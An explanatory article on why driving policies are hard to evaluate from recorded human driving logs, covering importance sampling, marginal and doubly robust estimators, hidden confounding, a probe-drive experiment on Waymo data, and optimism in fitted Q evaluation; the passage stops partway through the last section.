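# Why driving policies are hard to evaluate from recorded data, and why simulators are used instead of road tests

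## What does it mean to evaluate a driving policy from recorded drives?

A driving policy is the part of an automated car that decides what the car does next. It takes in data from cameras and other sensors and outputs either a control action (an amount of steering or braking) or a short planned path for a controller to follow. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network trained on recordings of human driving. Developers retrain these networks often and need to know how well each new version would drive and how often it would crash.

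Developers could let the policy drive and count the results, or they could work from logs, the recordings of past drives, which hold what a car sensed, what its driver did and what happened next. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) means trying to estimate, from logs that one driver produced, how a different policy would have performed. The logs already exist, every candidate policy can be tested on the same recordings, and nobody gets hurt. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) notes that testing on a fleet of real cars is impractical for the vast majority of researchers. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) argues that OPE in general is most valuable where a controlled experiment with the new policy would be impractical or unethical, and testing an untried policy in public traffic can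 easily be both. On driving data, however, the estimates are often badly wrong, so developers rely on simulators instead.

### Policies, trajectories and value

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions in sequence. At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$, which includes the car's position and speed, the positions of other road users, and the layout of the road. The policy $\pi$ gives each possible action $a_t$ a probability $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$. The world then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. This transition is also random, since the same lane change may meet a patient driver or an impatient one. A reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ scores each step, with crashes and rule violations counting as negative reward.

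A trajectory $\tau$ is the whole run of states and actions up to some last step $H$. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write its probability as

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{H} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $d_0$ describes the situations in which drives begin. Only the factor $\pi$ belongs to the policy. The starting situations and the world's responses follow the same rules whoever is driving, and nobody has a formula for $T$ on a public road.

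The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The policy's value is the total reward from a drive, averaged over many drives by that policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Real policies do not receive the full state. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy from the driver-assistance company comma.ai that receives only camera images and outputs a desired turning curvature and a desired acceleration. The same definitions apply, with the history of observations in place of the state.

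*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) specifies all of these quantities for a driving case. The scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of recorded traffic. The reward is a penalty for each step the car spends off the road or overlapping another object, so a drive's value is zero if it has no such steps and negative otherwise. A run lasts up to 80 steps of a tenth of a second each, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

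Two teams that make those choices differently can evaluate the same policy on the same roads and mean rather different things by its value. With $\gamma = 0.9$ at ten steps a second, a penalty one second into the run keeps about 35 per cent of its weight, and a penalty six seconds in keeps less than 0.2 per cent. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the later penalty would keep 55 per cent. The reward also leaves out progress, so a car that stopped in its lane would incur no penalty until something hit it.

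### A slow lorry

In an invented example, a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) in the slow lane of a dual carriageway, 50 metres behind a lorry doing 20 metres per second. In the overtaking lane, another car is 30 metres behind the first and travelling at 30 metres per second. The human driver brakes gently, settles in behind the lorry and lets the other car pass, and the log records this. A candidate policy, given the same scene, would change lane.

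The human here is the behaviour policy, the term for whichever driver, person or software, produced the logs. The candidate is the target policy, whose value we want to know. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2015) define the task as estimating the value of a given target policy from trajectories that a fixed behaviour policy generated. Other authors call the two the "logging policy" and the "evaluation policy".

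The log has a complete record of the braking, in which the speeds matched, the vehicles didn't touch, and the penalty was zero. It has almost no information about the lane change. The driver coming up from behind might have eased off, braked hard, or looked up too late. If the human braked at one metre per second squared, the candidate's car would be about 12 metres further along the road after five seconds and one lane across, with a view past the lorry that the logging car's cameras never had. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts comma.ai's openpilot software to drive in scenes reconstructed from logs, runs into the same difficulty, because for a state the human never visited, the log describes a different position, a different time and a different phase of the traffic.

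Levine and colleagues call such questions counterfactual queries, "what if" questions about a course of action that differs from the one in the data. Every candidate policy that needs evaluating raises them, because a policy that did exactly what the human did would have the human's value, and there would be nothing to estimate.

Recordings of other drivers might help. Some will have pulled out from behind a lorry with a faster car approaching, and if the logs contain enough of these cases, they provide some evidence about the outcome. Coverage is the degree to which the logs contain the situations and actions that the target policy would produce. Li and colleagues define this precisely using occupancy, $d^\pi(s,a)$, the discounted share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The minimum requirement is that the behaviour policy's occupancy is above zero wherever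 the target policy's is. Where it isn't, the logs alone cannot determine what the missing state-action pairs contribute to the target policy's value. More logs from the same driver will not help, because even ten thousand hours of recordings from a driver who never pulls out into a 30-metre gap will contain no example of it.

In practice no two traffic scenes are identical, so an analyst has to decide which ones count as the same situation. Li and colleagues describe each scene by 12 features, then sort the scenes into 40 overlapping clusters and the actions into 25 cells, which makes 1,000 combinations. Coarse groups make coverage look better, but they may put the lorry scene in the same cluster as scenes where the overtaking lane was empty.

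Much work on off-policy evaluation concerns online recommendation, where coverage is easier to arrange because the behaviour policy is a program whose owner can make it vary what it shows people. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) is about how best to do this so that the data can later be used to evaluate policies nobody has written yet. Human drivers can't safely vary their actions in the same way, for example by pulling out at random in front of faster traffic.

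Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the logs and those the target policy would create by driving. In the lorry case, it starts as soon as the policy steers out to overtake. Once in the overtaking lane, the policy has to choose how fast to pass and when to move back, each time from a state that is missing from this log, and its errors there can compound.

### Who is driving, and who reacts

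On the road, an action changes the next state, which changes what the sensors detect and so affects the next action. Open-loop evaluation removes this feedback. In the open-loop task of *NuPlan* (2021), a benchmark for planning software, the policy plans a path at every time step and receives a score for it, but the plan never moves the car. In the lorry case, the policy plans a lane change, and the next frame it receives comes from a car that is braking behind the lorry.

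Closed-loop evaluation lets the policy's output move a real or simulated car. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from open-loop evaluation by whether a model's actions affect what it observes later. This distinction doesn't specify how other road users behave, which simulators commonly handle in one of two ways.

In log replay, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the candidate does. The car in the overtaking lane had a clear road in the log, so in the replay it keeps to 30 metres per second and hits the candidate from behind six seconds after the start. A real driver with six seconds to react would very probably have slowed down. *NuPlan* cites earlier work in which most interventions in closed-loop simulation happened because a replayed vehicle drove into the tested car without reacting to it. *Lao Siji*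 describes a case similar to the lorry's, in which a policy stops when the human stopped but sets off again late, and a replayed vehicle hits it from behind.

The alternative is to use reactive agents, simulated road users that respond to the tested car. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a later account of the nuPlan benchmark, adds them because a replay quickly diverges from reality once the policy departs from the log. According to *nuPlan-R* (2025), the reactive agents in existing benchmarks typically follow a fixed rule such as the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a vehicle's acceleration from its desired speed and the time gap to the vehicle in front. A simulated vehicle following the tested car would therefore brake for it, but may not brake as late or as hard as a person would.

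Recorded images no longer match the simulated car's view once it leaves the recorded path, and the 2021 version of nuPlan did not try to correct them. According to *LaWanle* (2026), newer benchmarks reconstruct the scene from the log and render each view from the simulated car's current position.

| Setting | Who controls the car? | Do others react to it? | Is the sensor input real? |
|---|---|---|---|
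| Open-loop evaluation | The recorded driver; the policy's output only gets a score | No | Yes, recorded |
| Log replay | The policy | No, they repeat the log | No, once the car leaves the recorded path |
| Reactive simulation | The policy | Yes, by a rule or a learned model | No, the simulator supplies it |
| Road driving | The policy, often under human supervision | Yes | Yes, live |

The labels in papers do not always match these rows. *DriveE2E* (2025) calls its benchmark closed-loop but uses replayed traffic, so traffic in a "closed-loop" benchmark may not react to the policy. *NAVSIM* (2024) uses what it calls non-reactive open-loop simulation, which falls between the first two rows. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, treat the distinction between open and closed loop as the important one: an open-loop score describes the policy in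 situations that the expert driver reached, while a closed-loop score describes it in situations that the policy reached itself.

### Two practices under one name

Off-policy evaluation in the strict sense is not in the table because it does not require the target policy to drive anything. It uses a statistical estimator to compute an estimate of $J(\pi)$ from the logged trajectories and their rewards, for example by multiplying each logged reward by an importance weight that depends on how likely the event is under the target policy. The estimate is in units of reward, such as an expected penalty per drive.

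The driving case of Li and colleagues is an example of this. The behaviour policy is the logged human driver, and the target policy was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. To measure the error in their estimates, they approximated the true value by running the target policy once on each evaluation scene in Waymax, a driving simulator, so even this check on an estimate from real logs depends on simulation.

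The other practice is open-loop evaluation, and driving papers often call it offline evaluation. Codevilla and colleagues use that term for a model's prediction error on recorded driving. In its simplest form, for a set $V$ of recorded moments with human steering angles $a_i$ and predicted angles $\hat{a}_i$, the score is the mean squared error

$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i \in V} (a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2.$$

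Goff and colleagues at comma.ai report such a score under the heading "Off Policy Evaluation". They ran each policy at every time step of 1,500 held-out segments of human driving and reported the mean absolute error of its planned trajectory. The name is defensible because the data come from a driver other than the policy, but the score only measures how far the plan is from what the human did. It does not use a reward or estimate the policy's value.

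In the lorry example, the two practices can give opposite results. After five seconds, the candidate's planned path is a full lane to the side of the human's and about 12 metres ahead, which counts as a large error however the traffic would have responded. A value estimator, at least in principle, uses logged cases in which a driver did pull out and bases its estimate on how those drives went. If there were many such cases and they went well, the lane change gets a good value estimate despite its large error.

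A policy that reproduces the human's action in every situation has zero error, and its value equals the human's own, which an analyst can calculate by averaging over the logs. When a policy's error is above zero, the error does not determine its value. Yang and colleagues give the example of two trajectories equally far from the human's, one of them smooth and the other full of needless hard braking and acceleration.

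## Why does reweighting the logs fail for driving?

Suppose 1,000 logged drives contain the same scene, with a slow lorry ahead and a faster car coming up in the overtaking lane. The human pulled out in 100 of them, and a candidate policy would pull out half the time. An analyst can count each of the 100 overtaking drives five times, count each of the other 900 as five-ninths of a drive, and average the rewards. The result estimates how the candidate would have done, although it never drove. Statisticians call this method importance sampling, and call five and five-ninths the importance weights.

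*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) reports that reweighting has industrial uses where each decision is independent of the others. But a drive is a long chain of decisions, and the drivers in the logs do not choose at random.

### The weight of a whole drive

Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, worked out how to apply the idea to sequences of decisions. The weight of a logged drive is the probability that the target policy $\pi$ would produce it, divided by the probability that the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ would. For a drive of $H$ steps, numbered 0 to $H-1$, the trajectory formula gives

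$$w(\tau) = \frac{d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)} = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The starting conditions and the world's responses $T$ appear above and below the line, so they cancel. This is the great attraction of the method: the analyst needs only the two policies' action probabilities, and no formula for how traffic responds. Writing $G(\tau)$ for the discounted total reward of a drive, the estimate from $n$ logged drives is

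$$\hat J_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\tau_i)\, G(\tau_i).$$

An estimator is unbiased if its average, over all the logs that the behaviour policy might have produced, equals the true value. Here that average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[w(\tau)G(\tau)] = \sum_{\tau:\, p_{\pi_b}(\tau) > 0} p_{\pi_b}(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)}\,G(\tau) = \sum_{\tau:\, p_{\pi_b}(\tau) > 0} p_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau).$$

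The last sum is $J(\pi)$ without the drives that the target policy might produce but the behaviour policy never would. The behaviour policy must give nonzero probability to every action the target policy might take to guarantee that no drives are missing. When the rewards are penalties, every missing crash makes the target policy look safer than it is. In the extreme case, the target policy always pulls out from behind the lorry and the human never does. Every weight is then zero, so the estimate is also zero, the score of a perfect drive.

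Precup and colleagues also noticed that the weight contains factors it does not need. A penalty in the second second of a drive cannot depend on what the driver did in the seventh. Their per-decision importance sampling (PDIS) therefore gives each reward only the ratios up to its own step:

$$\hat J_{\text{PDIS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, r_t^{(i)} \prod_{k=0}^{t} \rho_k^{(i)}.$$

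Dropping the later ratios leaves the average unchanged because each ratio averages 1. In any state, $\sum_a \pi_b(a \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_b(a \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 1$. So PDIS is unbiased under the same coverage condition, and it usually varies less from one set of logs to the next. However, *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) gives a two-step problem in which the variance is 0.24 with PDIS and 0.12 with the whole-drive weight. Rewards at different steps can offset one another when they share a weight, and separate weights may undo this.

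### Eighty small disagreements

An unbiased estimate may still be useless if it swings wildly around the right answer. Each ratio $\rho_t$ averages 1, but its square averages more than 1 unless the two policies agree exactly. Suppose the squared ratio averages 1.1 and the ratios at different steps are independent. The squared weight of an 80-step drive then averages

$$1.1^{80} \approx 2{,}050.$$

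The statistician Art Owen gives the usual conversion into an amount of data, the effective sample size, in his lecture slides (Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*):

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With many drives and weights that average 1, this is about $n$ divided by the average squared weight. For 1,000 drives, it is 1,000/2,050, or roughly half a drive. (The formula never gives less than 1 when applied to actual weights, and a result close to 1 means that almost the whole estimate comes from a single drive.) Getting as much information as 100 ordinary drives provide would take about 205,000 logged ones.

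An average squared ratio of 1.1 reflects a very mild disagreement. Suppose the human's steering at a given moment follows a bell curve, and the candidate's follows an equally wide curve with a slightly different centre. The squared ratio averages 1.1 when the centres are 0.31 standard deviations apart. When they are one standard deviation apart, it averages 2.72, and the product over 80 steps (eight seconds of driving at ten steps a second) exceeds $10^{34}$. Even at an average of 1.1, the product over a minute is $1.1^{600}$, about $7 \times 10^{24}$.

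Owen's slides give an example from outside driving in which each sample's weight is the product of only ten factors. To estimate the probability that a ten-task software project would overrun badly, he sampled with every task made four times as long, on average, so that overruns would be common. His 10,000 samples had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one of them carried 43 per cent of the total weight.

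Jiang and Xie give the general form. If no single ratio exceeds $C$, and the total reward of a drive lies between 0 and $V_{\max}$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the error is at most of the order of

$$V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C^H}{n}\log\frac{1}{\delta}}.$$

The bound stays small if $C$ is about $1 + 1/H$. At 80 steps, this limits the candidate's probability of taking any action to 1.0125 times the human's, and few developers would need to evaluate a policy so close to the human.

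Discounting partly solves this problem for PDIS. The reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ as well as by the ratios, so the typical squared size of its term changes at each step by a factor of $\gamma^2$ times the average squared ratio. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the late terms shrink as long as that average stays below $1/0.81$, or about 1.23. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is about 1.02. A heavy discount makes the estimate more stable by giving almost no weight to rewards after the first few seconds.

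### Weighting situations instead of drives

Some of this variance arises even when the log contains enough information to evaluate the policy. Jiang and Xie describe a problem with one state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state. The behaviour policy picks between the actions at random, and the target policy always picks the same one. A modest log is enough to learn each action's reward. But importance sampling gives a non-zero weight only to sequences in which the behaviour policy happened to pick the target policy's action at every step, which over 80 steps is about one sequence in $10^{24}$. The method treats each sequence of actions separately, even when all the sequences pass through the same state.

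Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, proposed weighting the places instead. The value of a policy depends only on how much time it spends in each state taking each action, which is its occupancy $d^\pi(s,a)$:

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

So the analyst can give each logged moment a single weight, the ratio of the two occupancies, however far into the drive it comes:

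$$\hat J_{\text{MIS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, w(s_t^{(i)}, a_t^{(i)})\, r_t^{(i)}, \qquad w(s,a) = \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^{\pi_b}(s,a)}.$$

Marginal importance sampling (MIS) weights each state and action by how often the target policy reaches them relative to the behaviour policy. Liu, Tang and colleagues illustrate it with states arranged in a ring. The behaviour policy usually moves clockwise, and the target policy moves anticlockwise with the same probability. A long sequence from one policy is very unlikely under the other, so the variance of whole-trajectory weights grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. But both policies spend the same share of time in each state, so the MIS weight reduces to the ratio of their probabilities for a single action.

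Liu, Bacon and Brunskill showed that the MIS weight for a moment is the average of the multiplied-up weights over all the histories that could have led to it. Averaging removes the part of the variance that comes from how the car got there, and under some conditions the variance then grows with the square of the horizon instead of exponentially. On short problems, though, MIS can have higher variance than the other two methods, as it did in one of their two-step examples even with exactly correct weights.

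MIS has three requirements. The state must contain everything about the past that affects the future, since MIS treats two moments in the same state as interchangeable. The logs must still cover the new policy's behavior, but as state-action pairs instead of whole drives. And we must find $d^\pi$, the occupancy of a policy that has never driven. This depends on how the world responds, so the transition probabilities that cancelled out of the drive's weight matter again.

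Liu, Tang and colleagues get the ratio without an explicit model of the world. They require the weighted flow of logged visits into each state to match that state's weight, and search for the weights that minimize the worst violation of this condition across a large family of test functions. Li and colleagues instead fit models of the car's motion to the available drives, run the target policy inside them, and count how often it visits each state. Both methods rely on logged transitions, so neither has data for situations that the target policy reaches but the logs don't contain.

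### Adding a prediction to the weights

Another repair reduces what the weights have to multiply. Doubly robust estimation (DR), which Jiang and Li extended from single decisions to sequences in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, starts from a learned value function. This is a prediction $\hat Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow if the car takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the target policy drives from then on. Averaging it over the target policy's actions gives $\hat V(s)$. Working backwards from $D_H = 0$, the estimate for one drive is $D_0$, where

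$$D_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left(r_t + \gamma D_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t, a_t)\right).$$

In the doubly robust (DR) estimator, the importance ratio multiplies only the gap between what happened and what the value function $\hat Q$ predicted. If $\hat Q$ predicted a penalty of 0.2 for pulling out and the drive incurred exactly that, the gap is zero, and even a ratio of fifty leaves the estimate unchanged. If the prediction is wrong, the weighted gaps correct it on average, so DR is unbiased when the ratios are right, however poor $\hat Q$ is. When $\hat Q$ is zero everywhere, DR reduces to per-decision importance sampling (PDIS).

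Good predictions remove only the variance that comes from the behaviour policy's choice of action. Jiang and Li's variance formula also contains $\rho_t^2$ multiplied by the randomness of the reward and of everything later in the drive. This randomness remains even with a perfect $\hat Q$, which predicts only the average outcome. For example, when a car pulls out, the driver behind may or may not slow down, so the outcome of each drive differs from the average, and the ratios multiply that difference.

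The estimator is called doubly robust because, when the analyst has to estimate both the ratios and the value function, the result is still correct, given enough data, if either one is correct. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) extends this guarantee to an estimator that combines a value function with occupancy ratios. Having two estimates helps when their errors have different causes. On driving logs the errors often share a cause, because the analyst fits both estimates to the same recordings, and a scene missing from the recordings is missing for both.

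### Capping and rescaling the weights

Practitioners can also limit large weights, most simply by clipping, which replaces each weight $w$ with $\min(w, M)$ for some limit $M$. No drive can then dominate the estimate, but the estimate is no longer unbiased. When the rewards are penalties, clipping makes the candidate look safer than it is, because it shrinks the penalties of the drives with the largest weights. These are drives in which the human did something unusual that the candidate would do routinely. If one of them ended in a collision and should count 2,000 times, a limit of 10 removes 99.5 per cent of its penalty.

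Choosing $M$ is also a problem. In *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Udagawa, Kiyohara and colleagues (2023) note that measuring an estimator's bias is as hard as off-policy evaluation, because the bias depends on the target policy's true value. They also report that the best estimator depends on the policy being evaluated, the number of actions and the noise.

Self-normalising divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of drives:

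$$\hat J_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w(\tau_i)\,G(\tau_i)}{\sum_i w(\tau_i)}.$$

A huge weight now appears in the denominator as well, and the estimate always stays within the range of rewards in the logs. Precup and colleagues describe this version as biased but often faster and more stable in practice, and the bias shrinks toward zero as more logs are added. For 80-step drives, making the bias negligible may take more logs than anyone has. With fewer logs, the estimate can be little more than the score of the drive with the largest weight.

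*Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of trade-off. Its estimator smoothly reduces the influence of very large values instead of cutting them off. The paper tests it on an artificial quantity with a true average of 1 and occasional enormous values. With 100 samples, the estimator's mean squared error was 0.07, compared with 1.32 for a plain average. However, it had a bias of 0.16, which was no smaller at 10,000 samples.

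None of these adjustments can produce an outcome that the logs do not contain. If no logged drive includes a collision or a departure from the road, every reward is zero and stays zero whatever its weight. The plain, clipped, self-normalised and MIS estimates then all give the candidate a perfect score. Those logs also provide no examples of collisions for fitting a value function.

### What human driving logs leave out

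The theory assumes a behaviour policy with some randomness. Precup and colleagues require every action to have a non-zero probability in every state, and Jiang and Xie warn that the ratios can be infinite otherwise. But drivers on an empty motorway almost always keep to their lane. Controls are also continuous, so a candidate that outputs one exact steering angle will almost never match the logged angle, and its ratio is zero nearly everywhere. If the candidate's output has some spread, the ratios are finite but can still be large. Importance sampling cannot evaluate even a candidate whose steering has the same average as the human's at every moment and half the spread, because its squared ratio averages 1.5 per step, which multiplies up to more than $10^{14}$ over 80 steps.

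A recommendation system can record the probability of each item it shows, but human drivers have no such probabilities to record for their actions. Precup and colleagues say that their weighted methods need a behaviour policy that is known, depends only on the current state, and is given as explicit action probabilities, and that complex agents may meet none of these conditions. An analyst can train a model to estimate the human's probabilities, but the model's errors multiply along with the ratios. If the model puts the probability of each logged action just 5 per cent too low, the weight of an 80-step drive comes out about 60 times too large.

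Other road users make the number of possible states enormous. Whether pulling out is safe depends on details such as the speed of the car behind, the gap in front of the lorry, and whether the lorry is about to change lane. If each of ten nearby vehicles could be in only five distinguishable situations, there would be nearly ten million combinations. MIS needs logged visits to every combination the candidate would meet. A coarser description of the state reduces the number of combinations, but may omit the detail that determines what happens next. Whole-drive weights tolerate an incomplete state better, as Jiang and Xie point out, because they never treat two moments as the same. However, these weights explode as the horizon grows.

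*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* names another assumption, unconfoundedness, which means that given what the log records about a situation, the choice of action is unrelated to how each action would have turned out. This is guaranteed when software picks recommendations at random with known probabilities. It may not hold for human drivers, because they act on cues that the log may lack, such as eye contact.

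In a hypothetical example, a human driver repeatedly approaches a crossing without signals where a pedestrian stands at the kerb. Half the pedestrians meet the driver's eye and wait, and the other half are about to step out. The driver can tell them apart, drives on when they wait, stops when they are about to step out, and never hits anyone. The log records the pedestrian's position and the car's speed, but not eye contact. A candidate policy that has only the recorded information would always drive on. In the log, the human drove on half the time in what appears to be the same situation, so reweighting gives each of those drives a weight of 2 and each stop a weight of 0. All those drives ended safely, so the estimated collision rate is zero. On the road, the candidate would drive at half of the pedestrians just as they stepped out.

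The usual checks don't detect this error, which is called hidden confounding. Both actions are in the logs, the weights are small, and the effective sample size is adequate. A million more recordings would only make the analyst more confident in the same wrong answer. Adding the pedestrian's gaze to the recorded state would fix this case, but somebody has to know that gaze mattered, and drivers may not be able to list every cue they use.

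### A trial on Waymo's recordings

Li and colleagues tested PDIS, DR and MIS on the same driving task, using recorded human driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and the 80-step runs, discount of 0.9 and safety penalty described earlier. They trained the target policy with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that produces a policy with some randomness in its actions. The dataset records each vehicle's path but not its driver's control inputs, so they recovered the human's acceleration and steering by running a simple model of a car's motion backwards from the recorded path. This gives the actions but not the probability that a human would have chosen each one.

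The experiments covered seven combinations of logged drives and extra test drives, each repeated 50 times. Errors were measured as root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical distance between an estimate and the reference value. PDIS and DR broke down numerically in all seven combinations, with errors above 10. If each penalised step subtracts 1 from the score, the worst possible drive scores about −10 at this discount, so these errors are larger than the whole range of possible scores.

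MIS was stable but hardly improved with more data. Its RMSE fell by only 6 per cent, from 0.0403 with 500 logged drives to 0.0377 with 2,000. If chance variation between logs had been the main cause of error, four times the data would have cut the error by about half, so most of it must be bias, which stays the same however many drives are logged. Either missing coverage or a shortage of penalised steps in the human logs could cause this bias, and the published errors do not separate the two.

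The same methods also had trouble on a far easier problem in the same study, a grid of 15 squares with four possible moves and a horizon of 20 steps. The behaviour policy's probabilities were known exactly, and the true value was 3.016. Always estimating zero would have given a mean squared error of 9.1. The error for PDIS was 9.7 with 100 logged runs, 1,661 with 200 and 294 with 500. The jump at 200 shows that a few enormous weights can greatly increase the error, even when more data is available. MIS did better, with errors of 8.8, 8.0 and 5.7, but the behaviour policy rarely reached the part of the grid where the target policy usually was.

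Li and colleagues' remedy is to collect a few extra drives, which they call probes, in the places where the logs are thinnest. If $q(s,a)$ is the combined occupancy of logs and probes, they choose the probes to minimise

$$\Psi(q) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)}.$$

This quantity equals 1 when the combined data match the target policy's occupancy exactly, and it grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero anywhere the target policy goes. The car's motion also constrains the optimisation, because a probe cannot start in a rare situation and must drive there from an ordinary starting point. Because the target policy's occupancy is unknown, the team worked in three rounds. In each round, they fitted five neural-network models of the car's motion to the drives collected so far and simulated 200 target-policy drives in each model. They then solved for the best probes, ran them and added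 the results to the data.

The table gives the RMSE, multiplied by 100, for MIS on the logs alone and for three ways of choosing the extra drives. "Random" probes follow the logged driver 80 per cent of the time and otherwise pick a control at random.

| Logged drives | Probe drives | Logs only | Random probes | Target policy as probe | Chosen probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 4.03 | 2.88 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
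| 1,000 | 10 | 3.82 | 3.57 | 3.11 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 3.80 | 3.41 | 2.87 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.82 | 3.14 | 2.34 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3.83 | 2.85 | 1.88 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 3.86 | 2.51 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 3.77 | 3.00 | 2.07 | 1.13 |

Adding 50 chosen probes to 1,000 logs cut the error from 3.82 to 1.13, while doubling the logs to 2,000 left it at 3.77. The chosen probes did best in six of the seven settings; the exception was 500 logs and 100 probes, where running the target policy worked slightly better. Using 100 or 200 chosen probes instead of 50 did not reduce the error further. That may be chance, since the standard errors are between 0.09 and 0.16. It may also be because the scenes were sorted into 40 clusters. The team's analysis shows that when scenes in the same cluster have different rewards, an error can remain however much data there is.

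All of these errors were measured against a reference value from Waymax, so an RMSE of 0.0113 means close agreement with that simulator. If real drivers would respond differently from the simulated traffic, the error on the road could be larger by an unknown amount.

The probes also ran in Waymax. The method selects actions that the target policy would take but the human drivers seldom took, such as pulling out in front of the faster car in the lorry scene. Fifty probes of eight seconds each add up to less than seven minutes of driving, which would be a trivial amount of road testing only if the driving were ordinary.

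## Why do estimates from logs tend to be too optimistic?

An analyst can avoid importance weights by training a neural network to predict how much reward will follow each action, then averaging its predictions for the actions the candidate policy would take. Doubly robust estimation combines such a prediction, $\hat Q(s,a)$, with importance weights. Used alone, the predictions give stable estimates even when the weights would become very large. However, the predictions for actions missing from the logs are guesses, and in driving they tend to be too high.

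### Fitted Q evaluation

The usual way to train this network is fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which Le, Voloshin and Yue introduced in 2019. Kresse (2024), in *Deep Off-Policy Evaluation with Autonomous Racing Cars*, sets out the training loop:

1. Start with a network $\hat Q$ whose outputs are arbitrary.
2. Draw one step from the logs: a state $s$, the logged action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
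3. Run the candidate policy on $s'$ to find the action $a'$ it would take there.
4. Compute a target, $y = r + \gamma \hat Q(s', a')$, or just $y = r$ if the drive ended.
5. Adjust the network so that $\hat Q(s,a)$ moves closer to $y$.
6. Repeat from step 2, typically hundreds of thousands of times.

The value estimate averages the finished network's output over the starting states of the $n$ logged drives:

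$$\hat J_{\text{FQE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\hat Q(s_0^{(i)}, a)\right].$$

The network learns the value of the last step of a drive from the reward alone. Once that value is right, the target for the step before is right on average, and so on back to the start. FQE doesn't need the human's action probabilities, which is an advantage with driving logs. But it needs a new network for every candidate policy, and Kresse's networks each took two to four hours to train on one graphics card.

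The problem is in steps 3 and 4. The candidate chooses the action $a'$, but step 5 corrects the network only at actions that the logged driver took. If the candidate's choice never appears in the logs, its predicted value still goes into the targets, and no data ever corrects it.

### How a guess spreads

Suppose that in the lorry example the candidate copies the human for one second (ten steps), then pulls out where the human braked. Suppose also that pulling out there would incur an average penalty of 0.40, because the driver coming up behind sometimes brakes too late. The network's training data contain no example of this. They do contain many lane changes into empty lanes and the human's braking in this scene, none of which incurred a penalty, so the network might plausibly output −0.05 for pulling out.

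The logged step just before that moment had no penalty, so its target is $0 + \gamma \times (-0.05)$, when it should be $\gamma \times (-0.40)$. The network fits this wrong target accurately, and its new output becomes part of the target for the step before. At the start of the drive, the estimate is −0.02 instead of −0.14 with $\gamma = 0.9$, and −0.05 instead of −0.36 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

The training error can be almost zero even when the network's estimates are too high, because it measures only whether the network's predictions agree with the logged rewards and its own later predictions. The overestimate also spreads to predictions for other logged drives that pass through similar states.

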